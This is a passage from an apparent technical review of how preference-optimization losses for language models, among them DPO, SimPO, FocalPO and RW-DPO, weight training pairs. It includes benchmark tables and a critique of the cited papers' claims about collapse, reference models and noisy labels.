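These results don't follow the predicted pattern. Xu and colleagues write that collapses peak at γ = 0.7 to 0.8, but in their own figures the peak is at 0.25, and ordinary DPO had only 4 collapses. They also write that grade-school problems showed no collapse, but 44 of 50 margins collapsed on those problems at γ = 0.25. The collapses did no obvious harm, since the policy still ranked 99.5% of held-out pairs correctly at γ = 0.25.

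Their account of where a collapse ends is doubtful too. They report that falling margins stop at about 150 nats and attribute this to the pair regaining its weight. But at β = 0.1, a margin of 150 nats gives a weight of only about 3 in 10 million, and a margin that stopped there wouldn't count as a collapse in their test.

The experiment shows that large margins can fall again in a shared network, but it is weak evidence that concentration is the cause, because γ changes the direction of every update as well as the weights. In three other models, accuracy fell steadily as γ rose from 0.25 to 1. In Mistral-7B, for example, it fell from 98% to 83%. Whatever the mechanism, these results support pushing y_l down less strongly, as some remedies for likelihood displacement do.

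### Other weight functions

Several other methods also push y_w up and y_l down but weight pairs differently. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) proposes a loss without a reference model and lists the objectives of competing methods. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces DPO's weight on badly misordered pairs. Differentiating each objective gives the weights below.

| Method | Weight | On badly misordered pairs | On well-ordered pairs | Reference model |
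|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−βΔ) | approaches 1 | falls toward 0 | yes |
| SLiC-HF | 1 if D < δ, otherwise 0 | 1 | exactly 0 | no |
| SimPO | σ(m − βD̄) | approaches 1 | falls toward 0 | no |
| KTO | σ(u) · σ(−u) | falls toward 0 | falls toward 0 | yes |
| FocalPO | (1 − p) · p^k · (1 + k log p) | falls, then turns negative | falls toward 0 | yes |

D is log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), and D̄ is the same difference with each log probability averaged over the completion's tokens. The constants δ and m are target gaps. For FocalPO, p is σ(βΔ), the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded label, and k is a small exponent. For KTO, u is a single completion's implicit reward minus a reference point. (The list of objectives in *SimPO* has a sign error in KTO's term for y_l, which as printed would reward the policy for making y_l more probable.)

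SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss, max(0, δ − D), and adds supervised fine-tuning on y_w. Its preference term applies the unweighted objective's update at full strength until the gap D reaches δ, then stops. Meng and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with other methods on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, a "Base" model they had fine-tuned themselves and an off-the-shelf chat model, "Instruct". The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. CPO is DPO without the reference model, plus supervised fine-tuning on y_w.

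| Training | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 7.3 | 24.1 | 18.9 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SLiC-HF improved on the starting model in every column. So a constant weight need not ruin a model if the loss stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a finite size, though the fine-tuning term may also have helped keep the model stable.

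A weight that vanishes on misordered pairs can slow training. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* proposes MPO, whose preference term maximizes the probability σ(D) instead of its logarithm. The weight becomes σ(D) · σ(−D), which is at most 0.25. The paper says that DPO converged faster and attributes this to DPO's weighting by error, but gives no measurements. The formula makes this plausible, because if y_l starts out 20 nats more probable than y_w, MPO gives the pair a weight of 2 in a billion, while DPO starts it at 0.5. The paper suggests training with a logarithmic loss first and switching to MPO later.

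Even so, after one pass over Anthropic's dialogues, MPO without a reference model and DPO both averaged 62.0% accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the starting model. Emphasis on misordered pairs may therefore affect speed more than the final result.

### A falling weight without a reference model

SimPO keeps a falling weight but removes the reference model, so it helps to show which of the two explains DPO's stability. In Meng and colleagues' tests, SimPO outscored DPO in all four columns, whereas it should have degenerated if the reference model were essential. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model reached 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with SimPO and 40.3% with DPO.

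SimPO has no KL penalty either, yet Meng and colleagues report that its policies stayed close to the starting model. They credit a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the general ability of language models to learn new data without forgetting. All three could also stabilize a run with a constant weight, but they did not test one. So SimPO's success suggests that ordinary runs don't need the reference model, but not that the falling weight keeps the model from degenerating.

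On narrower data, SimPO's policy moves much further. When Xu and colleagues trained on 500 mathematics problems, divergence from the reference model grew 214-fold under SimPO and 2.6-fold under DPO. On the full MATH training set, it grew 418-fold and 2.3-fold. A policy can evidently move a long way without collapsing, since they don't report that the SimPO models became unreadable, and in separate runs on UltraFeedback, SimPO scored 0.3 to 2 points higher than DPO on IFEval.

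The size of SimPO's advantage over DPO is uncertain. Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral base model on UltraFeedback and reported AlpacaEval 2 scores of 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. Liu and colleagues also found 21.5% for SimPO, but their stronger DPO baseline scored 20.6%, which reduced the gap from 6.4 points to 0.9. In Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, SimPO beat DPO by 25 points on one DeepSeek model, but the score was the share of pairs in which the policy gave the correct answer the higher log probability. This measure favours SimPO, which trains almost exactly this quantity, while DPO trains the change from the reference model.

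Besides removing the reference model, SimPO averages log probabilities over tokens and adds a target gap m. Meng and colleagues warn that summing log probabilities without a reference model would force the policy to inflate the probability of long answers and increase the risk of degeneration. CPO, which sums log probabilities and has no reference model, scored below DPO in three of the four columns, so SimPO's advantage probably doesn't come from removing the reference model.

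SimPO's weight can also take longer to shrink than DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and m between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and m = 1, a pair with equal average log probabilities has a weight of 0.73. The weight falls to 0.1 when y_w's average log probability is 1.6 nats per token higher than y_l's, which is a total gap of 160 nats if both answers have 100 tokens. DPO at β = 0.1 reaches the same weight once the total gap has grown by 22 nats from its value under the reference model.

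### Less weight on badly misordered pairs

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO's weight as emphasizing pairs that the implicit rewards order wrongly. Liu and colleagues argue for reducing this emphasis. They cite earlier work that found DPO rarely corrects pairs the model misranks before training, "despite its gradient emphasizing these cases". The gradient does not specifically emphasize those pairs, since every pair starts with a weight of 1/2. Their method still tests whether it is useful to give extra weight to pairs that become misordered during training.

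FocalPO multiplies DPO's loss, −log p, by p^k. It adapts focal loss, which image-recognition systems use to concentrate on hard examples, but reverses the emphasis. The table below compares the weights at the paper's setting of k = 0.05. The last column is a control that multiplies the loss by 1 − p instead, to increase the emphasis on misordered pairs.

| βΔ | DPO | FocalPO | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
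| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

At k = 0.05, FocalPO's weight peaks at a reward margin of βΔ ≈ −2.25, where the pair is clearly misordered, although Liu and colleagues write that pairs with a margin near zero get the most weight. They also write that FocalPO shifts the focus to pairs the model already ranks correctly. Those pairs gain only a larger share of the batch's total weight, because FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO does. Below βΔ ≈ −20 the weight turns negative, and training pushes against the label.

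Liu and colleagues kept k fixed and trained a Mistral base model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model for one pass over the data. The table gives win rates in percent, with the AlpacaEval 2 scores adjusted for length.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 33.1 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 8.8 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
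| SimPO | 53.7 | 33.8 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| FocalPO | 54.7 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beat DPO by 6.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama and by 0.7 to 1.9 points in the other comparisons. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of a win rate near 34% is about 2 points, so the Arena-Hard differences could be chance. The control scored lower than DPO, which fits the argument against emphasizing misordered pairs. However, the control changes the weights far more than FocalPO does. At βΔ = 2, the control cuts the weight to a quarter of DPO's, so its model may have scored lower because it learned too little from well-ordered pairs.

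It is also unclear how such a small change in the weights could produce FocalPO's gains. In the Mistral runs, which used β = 0.01, a pair with a margin of −50 nats has a weight of 0.62 under DPO and 0.56 under FocalPO. A pair with a margin of +50 nats has a weight of 0.38 under DPO and 0.36 under FocalPO. The ratio between the two pairs' weights is therefore only slightly lower under FocalPO, at 1.57 compared with 1.65 under DPO.

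FocalPO weakens the rise in DPO's weight on misordered pairs, keeps the fall on well-ordered pairs almost unchanged, and trains at least as well as DPO. So if DPO's weighting does protect against degeneration, the protection probably comes from the fall in weight on well-ordered pairs. KTO, whose weight vanishes on both badly misordered and well-ordered pairs, gives this some support. It scored within a point of DPO on all three models in Xu and colleagues' IFEval runs. But it did much worse than DPO in Liu and colleagues' tests, and it differs from DPO in other ways too.

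### Correcting the weights for label noise

To undo the effect of flipped labels, a method has to weaken the pairs that carry them. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive how strong the correction must be. Let η be the share of correct labels that favour an answer A over B, and q the share among the recorded labels. If g_A and g_B are extra factors on the loss for labels that favour A and B, DPO reaches the optimum for clean data when

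log(g_A / g_B) = log( η/(1 − η) ) − log( q/(1 − q) )

Suppose correct labels favour A 90% of the time and annotators flip 20% of all labels. Then 74% of the recorded labels favour A, and DPO's optimal margin at β = 0.1 falls from 22 nats to 10. Restoring the 22-nat margin takes 3.2 times as much weight on the labels that favour A.

Nobody knows η in practice, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the factor for each pair from the sum and the difference of the two implicit rewards. To judge the factors without clean labels, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then check whether the policy still prefers the same answer. The network learns factors that make the policy's preferences more consistent across the two versions of the prompt.

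They tested the method on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, with labels randomly flipped at several rates, and report improvements over several DPO baselines that were larger at medium and high rates. One weakness is that consistency does not guarantee correctness, since a policy that has firmly learned a wrong label will prefer the same wrong answer for both versions of the prompt.

Luo and colleagues instead give each pair a reliability r between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded label, their model expects to see that label with probability r·p + (1 − r)·(1 − p). Differentiating the logarithm gives the weight

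(2r − 1) · p(1 − p) / [ r·p + (1 − r)(1 − p) ]

At r = 1, this is DPO's weight, 1 − p. It is zero at r = 0.5, and the update reverses when r is lower than that. Reducing r slightly below 1 greatly reduces the weight on pairs that the policy strongly contradicts. For example, if p is 0.01, lowering r from 1 to 0.9 cuts the weight from 0.99 to 0.07.

The method, RW-DPO, first trains with ordinary DPO, then alternates between estimating each pair's reliability r and training the policy. A penalty keeps r at exactly 1 unless the pair's margin is clearly negative compared with the spread of margins in the dataset. For pairs with such margins, r falls in proportion to how strongly the policy contradicts the label.

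Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, where 50% means the two models' answers were equally good. rDPO corrects the loss for a known flip rate, and PLC-DPO mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label.

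| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's advantage over DPO grew from 7.5 points with 10% of labels flipped to 20.6 points with 30% flipped. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO, even though Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate.

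RW-DPO succeeded even though it marked only about 30% of the flipped pairs as doubtful, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's models were just as good as RW-DPO's, although it did no better than chance at directing its corrections to flipped pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues had flipped no labels. Some of the original labels may be wrong, but much of the gain may also come from restraining updates on contradicted pairs, whether or not their labels are correct.

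Random flips are also easier to deal with than many real mistakes. In simulations where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO found 95% of the flipped pairs and wrongly marked under 1% of the correct ones. Human labellers are more likely to err when two answers are nearly equal in quality, and in those cases a single label gives almost no evidence of whether it is wrong.
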